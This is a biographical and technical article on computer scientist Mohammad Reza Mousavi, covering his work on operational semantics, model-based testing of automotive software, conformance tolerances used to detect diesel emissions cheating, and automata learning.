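# Mohammad Reza Mousavi, from formal semantics to the verification of autonomous systems

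## Career, posts and honours

Mohammad Reza Mousavi is a computer scientist who works on software testing and verification. He is professor of software engineering at King's College London and deputy head of its Department of Informatics for research. Before King's he held posts in the Netherlands, Iceland and Sweden, and at the University of Leicester. From 2020 he led the Verifiability Node, a UK consortium on verifying autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles. The consortium was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme of UKRI, the national research funder.

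Mousavi's doctorate was in formal semantics, the mathematical definition of what the programs of a language mean. He worked on structural operational semantics (SOS), which defines a language by rules that derive the steps of a whole program from the steps of its parts. This kind of semantics gives a precise account of everything a program can do. Anyone who wants to check a machine needs such an account to check it against, and the problem is harder for autonomous systems. Mousavi moved from the theory of these descriptions to using them on real software, first in railway signalling and then in cars.

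### Models, proofs and tests

A transition system describes behaviour as a set of states and labelled steps between them. For example, a machine that sells one kind of ticket for two pounds and accepts only one-pound coins has four states: idle, half paid, paid and refunding. Five steps connect them. The first coin moves the machine from idle to half paid, and the second moves it to paid. Printing the ticket makes it idle again. If the passenger presses "cancel" when the machine is half paid, it moves to refunding, and returning the coin makes it idle.

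A specification is a statement of what a system should do. For this machine, one might be that every ticket follows two coins, both inserted since the machine was last idle. Verification means checking a system against its specification, whether by proof, exhaustive search through the states, testing, or monitoring the system while it runs.

A three-line proof shows that two coins come before every ticket, however long the ticket machine runs. The machine issues a ticket only from the paid state. It enters the paid state only when a coin is inserted at half paid, and it enters half paid only when a coin is inserted at idle. Anyone can check four states by hand, but for systems with millions, a program called a model checker searches them.

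The proof covers every possible run of the transition system, but not of the physical machine in the station. If a worn sensor counts one coin as two, the proof still holds and the machine sells tickets at half price. Testing examines the machine itself, so a tester who inserts one coin and gets a ticket has found the fault. But no tester can try every sequence of coins and buttons, and a fault that appears only after the ten-thousandth sale may well go undetected.

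Model-based testing, which Mousavi gives as his main research area, uses the transition system to organise the tests. A program walks through the states and picks a sequence of inputs, such as a coin followed by "cancel". The same transition system then determines the correct response, which is a refund and nothing else. The model therefore supplies both the test and the means of judging its result, which testers call an oracle. According to an abstract listed under TU Delft's *M.R. Mousavi*, making the transition system is itself a complex task. Testing also requires a definition of conformance, the relation that holds when an implementation behaves as its model allows. The five steps above contain no clock, so they don't settle whether a machine conforms if it returns the coin after ten minutes. For an engine controller, timing may matter most.

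Software inside machines is a natural place to apply the method. Mousavi led the testing group at Halmstad University's Centre for Research on Embedded Systems (CERES) in Sweden. In the centre's *Presentation and Activity Report 2013* (2013), the group wrote that testing and debugging make up more than half of the cost of developing software. It added that embedded software depends so closely on its hardware that engineers often test it "too late and too little". It singled out concurrency faults, which arise when several things happen at once, as hard to find and extremely hard to reproduce. The ticket machine would have such a fault if it both returned a coin and printed a ticket when a passenger pressed "cancel" at the instant the second coin dropped. A tester might press the button a hundred times without hitting that instant.

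An autonomous system makes decisions and may act on them without human control. A driverless bus is autonomous in this sense, but the ticket machine is not, because its designer fixed every response in advance. The bus's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states as they can list the ticket machine's, such as "idle" and "half paid". Other people on the road also do things that no designer wrote down. Specifying how the bus should behave takes work too, because "brake for pedestrians" has to become a condition on distances, speeds and times before anyone can test it, and reasonable people may disagree about which condition is right.

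### Degrees and posts

Mousavi took his first two degrees at Sharif University of Technology in Iran. According to his earlier home page at King's, *Mohammad Reza Mousavi*, he received the bachelor's in computer engineering in 1999 and the master's in software engineering in 2001. He then went to Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he defended his doctoral thesis on 26 September 2005.

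Mousavi's Halmstad page of the same title gives the fullest set of dates for the years that followed. It lists him as assistant professor of computer science at Eindhoven from 2005 to 2012, with tenure from 2008, and as assistant professor in the university's electrical engineering department in 2005 and 2006. It also lists a postdoctoral post at Reykjavik University from 2006 to 2007, which overlapped with his work at Eindhoven. Because the dates are in whole years, it is unclear how he divided his time between the two universities.

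Mousavi worked in Reykjavik at the Icelandic Center of Excellence for Theoretical Computer Science, and kept his connection there after the job ended. He lists two projects on operational semantics with Icelandic research funding on his current page. He led one from 2007 to 2010 and worked on the other with Luca Aceto and Anna Ingolfsdottir from 2008 to 2010.

By then he was also taking on applied work. Between 2008 and 2012 he collaborated with Bas Luttik and Jaco van de Pol in INESS, a project on an integrated European railway signalling system funded by the European Commission. This work overlapped for about two years with his grants for the theory of language definitions, so his move from semantics to engineering can't be dated to a single year. From 2010 to 2013 he was also visiting faculty in the Embedded Software Group at Delft University of Technology, alongside his post at Eindhoven.

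Mousavi became an associate professor at Eindhoven in 2013 and left the same year to become professor of computer systems engineering at Halmstad. The year of the move is fairly certain, but the month is not. CERES reported that three new professors had come from abroad during 2013, and the staff list in the same report includes Mousavi as professor of computer systems engineering. His own list of Halmstad courses starts with a 2013 edition of Embedded Systems Programming.

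At Halmstad he worked more closely with industry and took part in projects on concurrent systems and automotive software. Besides the programming course, he taught one on testing and verifying embedded systems and offered doctoral students a course on refereeing scientific papers. From 2015 to 2017 he worked with Walid Taha, a fellow professor at the centre, on opening a master's programme to distance learners.

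While in Sweden he was also guest professor of software engineering at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. The exact dates are uncertain, but he taught a course there on testing and verification in 2015, 2016 and the spring of 2017.

He moved to the University of Leicester in about 2017, as professor of data-oriented software engineering. The latest course on his Halmstad page, which notes his move to Leicester, is the Gothenburg course of spring 2017. *Mohammad Mousavi*, his profile on a website shared by many computing conferences, dates back to 2 March 2018 and lists Leicester as his affiliation. He may have started at any point between those two dates, or a little earlier if he continued teaching in Gothenburg after the move. He was still at Leicester when he began to lead the Verifiability Node.

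The date of Mousavi's next move is much more certain. He wrote on his Leicester staff page that he would be at King's College London from 15 August 2021. He last changed the page on 1 July, before the move, but later pages support the date. *Mohammad Reza Mousavi*, a profile on the site of PeerJ, a scientific publisher for which he has edited, lists him at King's from August 2021, and the King's profile *Professor Mohammad Reza Mousavi* gives the same year.

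His research has shifted again at King's. On the older of his two home pages there, he described his main area as model-based testing applied to software product lines and cyber-physical systems. A software product line is a family of programs built on a common base, such as the versions of one controller that a manufacturer fits to different models of car. A cyber-physical system is software coupled to a physical process, as in an engine controller. His current page lists quantum systems first, ahead of both. The Formal System Analysis group at Eindhoven, where he used to be a professor, announced that he would visit in 2026 for a doctoral defence and give a talk on quantum testing. He still lists concurrency theory and structural operational semantics among his interests.

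### Prizes, editing and conferences

Two of Mousavi's papers have won best-paper awards, each shared with three co-authors.

Both concern automata learning, which addresses the difficulty of making models by hand. A program tries chosen inputs on an unknown system and infers its transition system from the outputs. Given a ticket machine and no manual, the program would try one coin, then two coins, then a coin and "cancel", and work out the machine's four states from what comes out.

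The earlier award came in September 2022 from SPLC, a conference on software product lines. Damasceno (2022) announced in *Best Paper Award at the SPLC'22* that the research track had given its prize to *Adaptive Behavioral Model Learning for Software Product Lines*. Mousavi wrote the paper with Shaghayegh Tavassoli (the first author), Ramtin Khosravi and Damasceno.

The other came in August 2025 from CONCUR, the International Conference on Concurrency Theory, which met that year in Aarhus, Denmark. The paper deals with systems whose parts run side by side and take some steps together. Learning such a system as a single block can take a great deal of work, because the numbers of states multiply. Three parts with ten states each may have a thousand combined states, whereas a learner that treats the parts separately has only thirty to find. But an outside observer often does not know what the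 parts are, or which actions belong to which part.

*Compositional Active Learning of Synchronizing Systems Through Automated Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works out how a system's actions are divided among its parts while learning a model of each part. It starts with a provisional division. If a contradiction between the combined models and the real system's behaviour shows that the division is wrong, the method revises it and continues. Over more than 630 example systems, their program CoalA cut the number of membership queries, which test whether the system can perform a given sequence of actions, by up to five orders of magnitude. For equivalence queries, which test whether a finished model is correct, the method scaled better only in systems where many things happened at once.

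The research portal at Eindhoven, co-author Thomas Neele's university, lists the CONCUR 2025 Best Paper Award under his name on the paper's page. According to the same page, Mousavi's share of the funding came partly from the Verifiability Node and partly from quantum computing projects, so money for autonomous systems helped pay for a prize-winning paper in concurrency theory, the field Mousavi started in.

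PeerJ credits him as academic editor of five papers, one published in 2016 and four in 2021 and 2022. Their subjects include a model checker, a way to verify models written in the engineering language MATLAB, and a method for extracting automata from neural networks, which is automata learning with a neural network as the unknown system. He also co-wrote the book *Modeling and Analysis of Communicating Systems* and taught a doctoral course with the same title at Halmstad.

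He has chaired or co-chaired the programme committees of several smaller meetings. A programme committee is the panel of researchers that decides which papers a conference accepts. On his current page Mousavi names four:

- the CyPhy workshop on cyber-physical systems in 2016, with Rafael Wisniewski and Christian Berger;
- Topics in Theoretical Computer Science in 2017, with Jiri Sgall;
- the Brazilian Symposium on Formal Methods in 2018, with Tiago Massoni;
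- the ITEQS workshop in 2019, with Birgitta Lindström and Eduard Enoiu, on testing qualities of software beyond its basic functions.

He also regularly serves as a member or subject-area chair on the committees of larger conferences, including ICSE and ASE in software engineering and FM in formal methods.

Some of his service is aimed at people outside the field. He and his colleagues answered a UK government call for evidence on the future of connected and automated mobility, and he took part in a public conversation about autonomous vehicles with Siddartha Khastgir, Jack Stilgoe and others. Al Jazeera and BBC Radio 4 have featured the group's research and outreach, as has Discovery Education in material for primary-school children.

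## Doctoral work on the semantics of programming languages

When computer scientists design a programming language or add features to one, they have to define what its programs mean and prove that the definition behaves sensibly. A small change to the language may mean redoing the proofs. In his Eindhoven thesis, *Structuring Structural Operational Semantics*, Mousavi (2005) looked for ways to derive such results from the written form of the definition alone.

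He had three supervisors. Jan Friso Groote led his group at Eindhoven. Gordon Plotkin, of the University of Edinburgh, had introduced SOS in a 1981 report, which had about 900 citations by the time of the thesis. Michel Reniers supervised the work from day to day and co-wrote all the papers that the main chapters draw on.

Mousavi claimed "the possibility of establishing a general yet structured framework for Structural Operational Semantics". He wanted the framework to be general enough to cover more languages, including ones nobody had yet devised, and structured enough that a designer could infer precisely defined properties of a language without going into its details each time. He granted that existing frameworks might already prove the claim as worded, and set out to make them more general and more structured.

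### How the rules define a language

The thesis begins with a small language that has assignments, conditionals and a semicolon for sequential composition, which runs one program after another. A state is a pair ⟨P, M⟩, where P is the program still to run and M is the memory. The program "skip" has terminated. Slightly simplified, the rules that matter for a program of two assignments are these:

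- Assignment rule: ⟨x := v, M⟩ → ⟨skip, M′⟩, where M′ is M with x set to v.
- First-part rule: if ⟨P, M⟩ → ⟨P′, M′⟩, then ⟨P ; Q, M⟩ → ⟨P′ ; Q, M′⟩.
- Hand-over rule: if P has terminated and ⟨Q, M⟩ → ⟨Q′, M′⟩, then ⟨P ; Q, M⟩ → ⟨Q′, M′⟩.

Take the program x := 1 ; y := 2, with both variables at 0. The assignment rule gives a step for the first statement alone:

⟨x := 1, (x = 0, y = 0)⟩ → ⟨skip, (x = 1, y = 0)⟩

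This is exactly what the first-part rule needs as its premise, the condition after "if". With y := 2 as Q, the rule gives a step for the whole program:

⟨x := 1 ; y := 2, (x = 0, y = 0)⟩ → ⟨skip ; y := 2, (x = 1, y = 0)⟩

The first part has now terminated, so the hand-over rule applies, and the next step ends in ⟨skip, (x = 1, y = 2)⟩. Each step has a short proof of this kind, and a program can take a step only if such a proof exists. A handful of rules therefore generates a transition system for every program in the language.

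### Bisimilarity and congruence

Different programs may behave alike, and a theory of programs needs an exact definition of "alike". The thesis mostly uses bisimilarity. The notation p –a→ p′ means that p can take a step labelled a and become p′. A relation between programs is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates p to q, every step p –a→ p′ has a matching step q –a→ q′, and every step q –a→ q′ has a matching step p –a→ p′, with p′ related to q′ in both cases. Two programs are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

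Bisimilarity is stricter than comparing the sequences of actions that two systems can perform. Imagine two ticket machines that take a coin and sell either a single or a return. In one, the passenger chooses after paying. The other, after taking the coin, enters at random a state that sells only singles or a state that sells only returns. Both allow the sequences "coin, single" and "coin, return", but they aren't bisimilar, because the second machine can't match the first machine's sale of a return once it is in its singles-only state.

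An equivalence is a congruence if replacing a part by an equivalent part leaves the whole equivalent. In symbols, if p is equivalent to p′ and q to q′, then f(p, q) is equivalent to f(p′, q′) for every operator f that builds larger programs from smaller ones. Engineers need congruence to check a large system piece by piece. If each of three ten-state parts is bisimilar to a four-state version, and bisimilarity is a congruence, then combining the smaller versions gives a system that is bisimilar to the original but has at most 64 states instead of up to 1,000. Engineers can then use the smaller system to check any property that bisimilarity preserves.

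Bisimilarity isn't a congruence in every language. Mousavi gives a tiny example with two constants, a and b, and a single rule, f(a) –l→ f(a). Neither constant can take a step, so a and b are bisimilar. Yet f(a) can take a step and f(b) cannot, because the rule depends on the name of f's argument and not on what the argument can do.

Groote and Frits Vaandrager had found a restriction on the shape of rules, the tyft format, that excludes such cases. The left-hand side of a rule's conclusion must be one operator applied to distinct variables, so f(x) is allowed there but f(a) is not. Each premise must lead to a fresh variable. If every rule of a language has this shape, bisimilarity is a congruence for that language. One can check the shape without understanding what the language is for. Mousavi based several of his own formats on tyft.

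### Commutativity from the shape of the rules

An operator is commutative if the order of its arguments makes no difference. Parallel composition, written p ∥ q, ought to have this property. In its simplest form the two programs interleave, which means that one or the other takes each step, and two rules define it:

- if p –a→ p′, then p ∥ q –a→ p′ ∥ q;
- if q –a→ q′, then p ∥ q –a→ p ∥ q′.

Mousavi devised a format that lets a designer confirm commutativity by comparing rules. Each rule for the operator must have a mirror rule, with the same premises and the same conclusion once the two arguments are swapped. Swapping p and q throughout the second rule above gives "if p –a→ p′, then q ∥ p –a→ q ∥ p′". This has the same premise as the first rule, and its conclusion differs only in the order around ∥, so the two rules mirror each other.

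To see why this is enough, suppose that p ∥ q steps to p′ ∥ q because p –a→ p′. By the second rule, the same premise gives q ∥ p –a→ q ∥ p′. If q moves instead, the first rule gives the matching step. Either way, the results are again the same two programs in opposite orders, so the argument applies to every later step. The relation that pairs each r ∥ s with s ∥ r is therefore a bisimulation, and p ∥ q is bisimilar to q ∥ p for all p and q.

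Many languages have a third rule that lets both programs move at once, for example when one sends a message and the other receives it. That rule is its own mirror if the function that combines the two labels gives the same result in either order. Mousavi's general theorem also covers operators with more than two arguments, and mirror rules that match only after further swaps inside larger expressions.

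Sequential composition fails the test because the language has no mirror image of its first-part rule. Under that rule, leaving memory aside, if p –a→ p′, then p ; q –a→ p′ ; q. The mirror image would let the second program take a step while the first stays unchanged, so that if q –a→ q′, then p ; q –a→ p ; q′. The hand-over rule is the closest to this, but it also requires p to have terminated, and it drops p from the result. Sequential composition should fail the test, since x := 1 ; x := 2 leaves x at 2 and the reverse order leaves it at 1.

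An operator can fail the test and still be commutative, because the format is sufficient for commutativity but not necessary. Suppose an operator f has one rule, which lets f(p, q) do a if p can do a, and no program in the language can do a. There is no matching rule for q, so f falls outside the format. But f(p, q) and f(q, p) both do nothing, so f is commutative.

Mousavi also tried to find a format for associativity, the law that p ∥ (q ∥ r) is equivalent to (p ∥ q) ∥ r. The nested operators required so many case distinctions that he called the resulting format "far from elegant" and left it out.

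### Equations alongside rules

Some designers shorten a definition by adding equations to it. For example, they might give only the first rule for ∥, then add the equation p ∥ q ≡ q ∥ p and a general rule that lets equated programs take the same steps. Robin Milner used such equations, known as structural congruences, to define the π-calculus, a language for processes that pass names to each other.

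Mousavi showed that adding equations to a semantics, though convenient, can destroy congruence even when every ordinary rule is in the tyft format. In one counterexample, the constants a and b each have a single step, labelled l, that leads to a, so they are bisimilar. Adding the equation a ≡ f(b) gives f(b) the step of a, but f(a) still has no steps, so replacing b with a changes the behaviour of the whole program.

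His remedy was to allow only two forms of equation. One has a single operator on each side, applied to distinct variables, as in p ∥ q ≡ q ∥ p. The other defines an operator that has no rules of its own and occurs in no other equation, as in !p ≡ p ∥ !p, where !p stands for unlimited copies of p running in parallel. In this second form, every variable on the defining side must also appear on the side being defined.

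He then dropped the restrictions one at a time and found a counterexample for each. With the same a and b as before, if an equation repeats a variable, as in f(x, x) ≡ a, then f(a, a) can take a step but f(a, b) cannot. If c appears in two equations, c ≡ a and c ≡ g(b), then g(b) can take the step of a by way of c, but g(a) cannot take any step.

Even declaring an operator associative can make bisimilar programs behave differently in the same context. Let p • q be an operator that takes its first step from p and then becomes ordinary parallel composition. Let 0 be the program that does nothing and α the program that does one action and stops. Then 0 and 0 • α are bisimilar, since neither can take a step. If a designer declares • associative, α • (0 • α) becomes the same as (α • 0) • α, which can perform α twice, while α • 0 can perform it only once. Mousavi pointed out that for the usual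 parallel and choice operators of the small language in his case study, associativity follows from the rules as a theorem, so the designer does not need to add it.

These examples show that if the format is loosened in the obvious ways, it no longer guarantees that bisimilarity is a congruence for every language. A language that breaks one of the restrictions may still have this property, but its designer will have to prove it separately.

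### Extending a language and trying it out

Language designers often want to add a feature without disturbing existing programs. The traditional safeguard is a conservative extension, in which old programs gain no new steps. Mousavi argued that this is too strict for a common case, the addition of time. For example, a program that can perform an action a and then stop can also wait in some timed languages. Waiting adds a step labelled 1, for one unit of time, from the program back to itself, so the extension isn't conservative even though the old behaviour is intact.

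He therefore proposed orthogonal extensions, in which old programs keep exactly their old steps under the old labels, and two old programs are equivalent in the new language exactly when they were equivalent in the old one. Adding a waiting step from every old program to itself satisfies this definition. He proved the result for twelve notions of equivalence, so it doesn't depend on choosing bisimilarity.

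He also began to automate the theory with a prototype written in Maude, a language that computes by rewriting expressions. A designer types in the rules, and the program checks them against a congruence format called GSOS and a test for conservative extensions. For the faulty rule f(a) –l→ f(a), it reported that the rule "has more than one operator in its source of conclusion". The prototype could also run programs step by step from their rules, but circular rules, such as one that lets the term a take a step if a can take that step, made Maude crash.

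### Data, time and programs as messages

Most formats at the time were for programs without memory. Real programs carry data such as stored values, clock readings, or the continuous variables of a physical process, and Mousavi found that "equivalent" can be defined in more than one way for such programs.

The programs "if x = 0 then y := 1 else y := 2" and "y := 1" behave alike when x starts at 0, but not when it starts at 5. State-based bisimilarity compares programs from one given memory, so it equates these two only when x starts at 0. With x := 1 placed in front of both and the condition changed to x = 1, the programs behave alike from every starting memory, which makes them initially stateless bisimilar. But a third program running in parallel could set x to 0 between their two steps, and then one would finish with y at 2 and the other with y at 1. Stateless bisimilarity, the strictest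 of the three notions, allows for any change to the memory between steps, so it distinguishes them.

Mousavi gave a congruence format for each notion. The strictest equivalence needs the fewest restrictions on rules, because it already allows for any change to the data. He tried the formats on published languages. HyPA is a language for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change. Initially stateless bisimilarity is a congruence for its sequential part but not for parallel composition. The designers of χσ, a language for simulating discrete-event systems, had based their congruence proof on a format whose applicability Mousavi seriously doubted. He reached the same conclusion by showing that all the rules of χσ fit his own format for stateless bisimilarity.

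He developed the last of the new formats with Jamie Gabbay and Reniers for higher-order processes, which can send programs to each other as messages, so the label on a step may contain a program. Ordinary bisimilarity requires matching labels to be identical as text, so it distinguishes two processes that send different but equivalent programs. Higher-order bisimilarity requires only that the programs sent be equivalent. Mousavi showed by example that either notion can be a congruence in a language where the other is not, so he gave each its own format.

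### From the thesis to a survey and a textbook

The thesis chapter on existing rule formats grew into a journal survey, *SOS Formats and Meta-Theory*. In it, Mousavi, Reniers and Groote (2007) counted some 20 formats added since Robert de Simone published the first in 1985. They arranged the formats in a diagram with the most general at the top, and marked each with the kinds of rule it permits and the theorems it guarantees. They wrote mainly for people who want to use a format, and recommended a 2001 overview to researchers who want to develop new ones.

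The survey explains how rules are complicated by negative premises, which are conditions that something cannot happen. Designers need such premises to express priorities, for instance when a program c may do a only if it cannot do something more urgent. But a rule that lets c do a if c cannot do a contradicts itself. A pair of rules can also be ambiguous. If one lets c do a when it cannot do b, and the other lets c do b when it cannot do a, the rules do not determine which of the two c can do. Mousavi and colleagues set out conditions that exclude both problems. One is that the possible steps can be ranked so that a negative premise always concerns steps of lower rank than the rule's conclusion.

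Mousavi and Reniers later returned to associativity with another co-author and found a format for it. They then described it in an overview of how to read algebraic laws off rules, written with Luca Aceto and Anna Ingolfsdottir of Reykjavik University. Aceto had sat on Mousavi's thesis committee. In the overview, Mousavi and his co-authors explain that associativity had been awkward because proving it requires looking two layers deep, while congruence can mostly be proved one rule at a time. With n rules of m premises each, a proof of associativity may involve n^m cases. The format keeps the cases manageable by admitting only seven simple types of rule, with six conditions on which types may occur together.

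Parallel composition, choice and the disrupt operator of the specification language LOTOS all pass. Under disrupt, the first program runs until the second takes a step and replaces it, as an exception handler might.

The same overview includes a format for idempotence, the law that a choice between p and p is equivalent to p. For one timed language, Aceto and colleagues needed the fact that time passes deterministically, because time in that language passes in both alternatives at once. If waiting could turn p into either of two different programs, the two copies of p might end up different, and a single p might have no matching step.

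Mousavi and Groote also wrote the textbook *Modeling and Analysis of Communicating Systems*, which MIT Press published in 2014. It teaches one language, mCRL2, in depth. Readers learn to describe systems as communicating processes with data and time, to state requirements as logical formulas, and to check those requirements with software. mCRL2 descends from µCRL. In his thesis, Mousavi had tried his formats for data on the timed version of µCRL, among other examples.

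## Testing cars, emissions software and concurrent systems against models

In his thesis, Mousavi could prove properties of a language because he had all its rules. The companies he worked with at Halmstad had long standards documents and code from many suppliers, and they needed to know whether the code met the standards. Testing can answer that question at least partly, even when the tester can't see the source code.

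### Car software and the AUTOSAR standard

AUTOSAR is a car-industry standard for the basic software that runs on a vehicle's control units. Before AUTOSAR, a manufacturer appointed one preferred developer to write the software for all its hardware suppliers. Arts and Mousavi (2015) explain in *Automatic Consequence Analysis of Automotive Standards (AUTO-CAAS)* that a hardware supplier can now hire any developer whose software conforms to the standard. Components from different developers should be interchangeable.

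In practice the standard leaves room for interpretation, which developers use to make their products faster than their competitors'. Conformance tests also have "gray areas", mainly because the standard doesn't fully specify the context in which a component will run. Two developers may make defensible choices that conflict, and the conflict appears only when someone combines their components. According to Halmstad University's *AUTO-CAAS*, developers can justify such deviations as long as nobody has analysed the consequences.

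Mousavi led AUTO-CAAS, a three-year project to do this analysis, funded by the Swedish Knowledge Foundation. Thomas Arts and John Hughes, the co-founders of QuviQ, contributed their testing tool QuickCheck and a formal model of the standard. ArcCore supplied an open-source implementation to test, and Wojciech Mostowski worked on the project at Halmstad. Arts and Mousavi give March 2013 as the start, but the grant number begins with 2014, so the start date is uncertain.

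Mostowski, Arts and Hughes (2017), in *Modelling of Autosar Libraries for Large Scale Testing*, demonstrate the method on a circular buffer, a fixed-size queue in which software components store data. Their model is a short program that keeps a list of what the buffer should contain. For each operation, the model defines when a test may call it, what arguments to try, what the call should return and how the list changes. QuickCheck generates random sequences of permitted calls, runs them on the real code and compares the results with the model. For example, if a test pushes A and then B into an empty buffer and removes one item, the model predicts A, so getting B would be a deviation.

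A random test may fail only after a long series of calls, most of them irrelevant. QuickCheck therefore "shrinks" a failing test by searching for a shorter sequence or simpler data that still produces the failure, which can leave an engineer with fewer calls to study.

ArcCore's buffer passed 100 random tests, and thousands more found no errors. But the model excludes tests that push an item into a full buffer, so the results don't show how the buffer handles overflow. If one developer's buffer refused new messages when full and another's overwrote the oldest message, both could pass. A component that always checks for free space would work with either buffer, but one that waits only when a message is refused would lose messages with the second.

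To trace such deviations, Arts and Mousavi planned to use the tests to produce a compact summary of how each component departs from the model. A program would then search through combinations of these summaries, either forwards from known deviations to predict failures or backwards from an observed failure to find its cause.

The buffer study includes a simpler way to examine the consequences of deviating from the model. QuickCheck can replace the real buffer with an emulated one that follows the model, a technique known as mocking. The tester can then check every call that another component makes to the buffer, and can also build in a known deviation, such as overwriting the oldest message, to see whether the rest of the system fails.

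It is less clear how much of the full plan the project carried out. Halmstad University lists three publications from it: the 2015 plan, a 2016 paper with preliminary results on modelling failures, and the buffer study, which Mostowski and colleagues call small compared with QuviQ's commercial models. The underlying testing method was already in industrial use. SP, a Swedish technical research institute, used QuviQ's framework to certify software for Volvo Cars.

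Mousavi's group also worked on testing whole families of similar products. A controller with ten optional features may come in as many as 1,024 versions, too many to test each from scratch. Halmstad University's *Research in Model-Based Testing and Verification* lists several papers on the subject with Harsh Beohar, a postdoctoral researcher there from 2013 to 2015, and the doctoral student Mahsa Varshosaz. Beohar and Mousavi based conformance tests on featured transition systems, which describe a whole family in one model by marking each step with the features it requires. Varshosaz adapted an existing test-generation method so that work done for one product could be reused for others. According to Halmstad University's *New testing techniques for safer software development*, this reduced the time to generate tests by up to 50 percent, a figure that doesn't include the time to run them.

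### Conformance within tolerances

A car's speed, unlike the item a buffer returns, is never exactly right, so a tester has to decide how much error to allow in both value and time. Mousavi worked on this problem in a companion project on concurrent systems. Halmstad University's *EFFEMBAC* lists his 2015 overview, with N. Khakpour, of the competing definitions of conformance, and a 2017 paper on sound conformance testing with Hugo Araujo, Morteza Mohaqeqi and others.

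Suppose a driver has to follow a planned speed and reacts one second late:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned speed (km/h) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Driven speed (km/h) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 43 | 41 |

The two rows differ by up to 20 km/h when compared second by second, so the drive fails if the tolerance is 5 km/h. If the tester also allows a timing error of one second, the planned 20 km/h at second 2 matches the driven 22 km/h at second 3, and the planned 40 km/h at second 3 matches the driven 43 km/h at second 4. The largest remaining difference is 3 km/h, so the drive passes.

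This is hybrid conformance, which has a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε. Every point on each curve must have a partner on the other that is at most τ away in time and at most ε away in value. If only the points on the planned curve needed partners, the driver could add a burst of speed that matches nothing in the plan.

Hybrid conformance ignores the order of events. With τ at one second, readings of 10 then 50, taken a second apart, perfectly match readings of 50 then 10. Skorokhod conformance, which is stricter, lets the tester stretch or shift time but not reorder events, so it can distinguish a rise from a fall.

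### A diesel car on the test bench

*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) uses these ideas to look for system doping, which it defines as an intentional change to a system's behaviour that works against its user or society. One example is a device that rejects other makers' chargers. Mousavi's co-authors included Sebastian Biewer and Holger Hermanns of Saarland University and two automotive engineers, Michael Fries and Thomas Heinze.

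Their main example was the diesel emissions scandal. From autumn 2015, it emerged that millions of diesel cars had devices that made exhaust cleaning less effective on the road than in the official test. In the European Union's test, the New European Driving Cycle, cars followed a single 1,180-second speed profile under fixed conditions, so software could easily recognise the test.

Biewer and colleagues call a car clean if similar drives produce similar emissions. If two drives have conformed within the input tolerances up to some moment, their emissions at that moment must conform within the output tolerances. An earlier definition, which Biewer and Hermanns had also worked on, compared values only at the same instant. That definition would put the late driver in the table up to 20 km/h off the plan. With a tolerance of 5 km/h, the two drives would count as different, so the car would pass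 however much it emitted.

A wider tolerance on speed or timing makes the test harder to pass because more drives count as comparable, while a wider tolerance on emissions makes it easier.

If the driver is a second late, the emissions should come a second late too, so a refined definition shifts the expected output to match. Biewer and colleagues also devised a logic, HyperSTL*, in which a formula can compare two runs and store a value from one moment for use at another. A monitoring program can evaluate such formulas on recorded data.

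In November 2020 the team put a three-year-old Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine on a test bench. The car emitted an average of 182 mg/km of nitrogen oxides over two runs of the official cycle, compared with the model's legal limit of 80 mg/km and the 60.8 mg/km listed in its documents.

They then drove three variants, twice each. The first reordered stretches of the urban part of the cycle, the second was two full cycles back to back, and the third added a wave of up to 5 km/h to the speed. A drive counted only if its speed stayed within 15 km/h of the official cycle, after allowing for the planned reordering or repetition. The team treated emissions more than 180 mg/km above the baseline as doping.

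| Drive | Emissions (mg/km) | Above baseline | Largest speed gap (km/h) | Exact timing | Up to 3 s of timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, first | 392 | 210 | 16 | does not count | doping |
| Reordered, second | 316 | 134 | 11 | passes | passes |
| Doubled, first (second half) | 382 | 200 | 15 | doping | doping |
| Doubled, second (second half) | 408 | 226 | 25 | does not count | doping |
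| Wave, first | 483 | 301 | 18 | does not count | doping |
| Wave, second | 632 | 450 | 13 | doping | doping |

With exact timing, two of the six drives count as evidence of doping. Allowing a timing error of two seconds raises the number to four, and allowing three seconds raises it to five, although the emissions are the same.

The other tolerances matter as much. With a speed tolerance of 10 km/h and exact timing, none of the six drives would have counted, so the car would have passed everything. If the emissions threshold were raised from 180 to 230 mg/km, all but the two wave drives would pass, whatever the timing tolerance. Lowering it to 130 would turn the one remaining pass into a failure. Biewer and colleagues describe their tolerances as generous to manufacturers, which is fair for the emissions threshold because it lets emissions almost double. But a "clean" verdict means little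 unless the tester also reports how many drives counted.

Doping implies intent, which emissions figures can't prove on their own. The doubled cycle is perhaps the strongest evidence. Many common cleaning systems work better when the engine is hot, as it is in the second half, yet emissions rose to nearly twice those of the first half. Biewer and colleagues found no physical explanation, and noted that a simple timer set to 1,180 seconds could detect the end of the official test. They thought the increases of 2.7 and 3.5 times in the wave drives were too large to be explained by extra acceleration alone, though it might account for some of the rise.

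Still, the tests covered only one car, with two runs of each variant. Its cleaning system may also have regeneration phases that an outsider can't predict, which makes single runs harder to compare. The first halves of the doubled drives were ordinary official cycles, so they give some idea of normal variation. Their emissions were 47 and 25 mg/km above the baseline, differences far smaller than the threshold.

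### Learning models from running systems

In its account of EFFEMBAC, Halmstad University listed the scarcity of models as one of three obstacles to model-based testing. Another was that current methods didn't scale up to concurrent systems. Mousavi's work on automata learning has addressed both.

This work began within AUTO-CAAS. A failed test gives an engineer one sequence of calls that fails, but tracing a failure through a whole car takes a more general description of the faulty component. In *Generation of Failure Models through Automata Learning* (2016), Kunze, Mostowski and colleagues, including Mousavi and Varshosaz, presented preliminary ideas and results on learning such descriptions for AUTOSAR software.

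For a membership query, the learner tries a sequence of actions on the system. Once it can build a consistent model from the answers, it checks the model with an equivalence query. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, a sequence that only the model or only the system can perform. The learner uses the counterexample to improve the model and tries again. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real machine with certainty, so testers approximate it with many systematic tests. The final model may therefore be wrong about behaviour that those tests missed.

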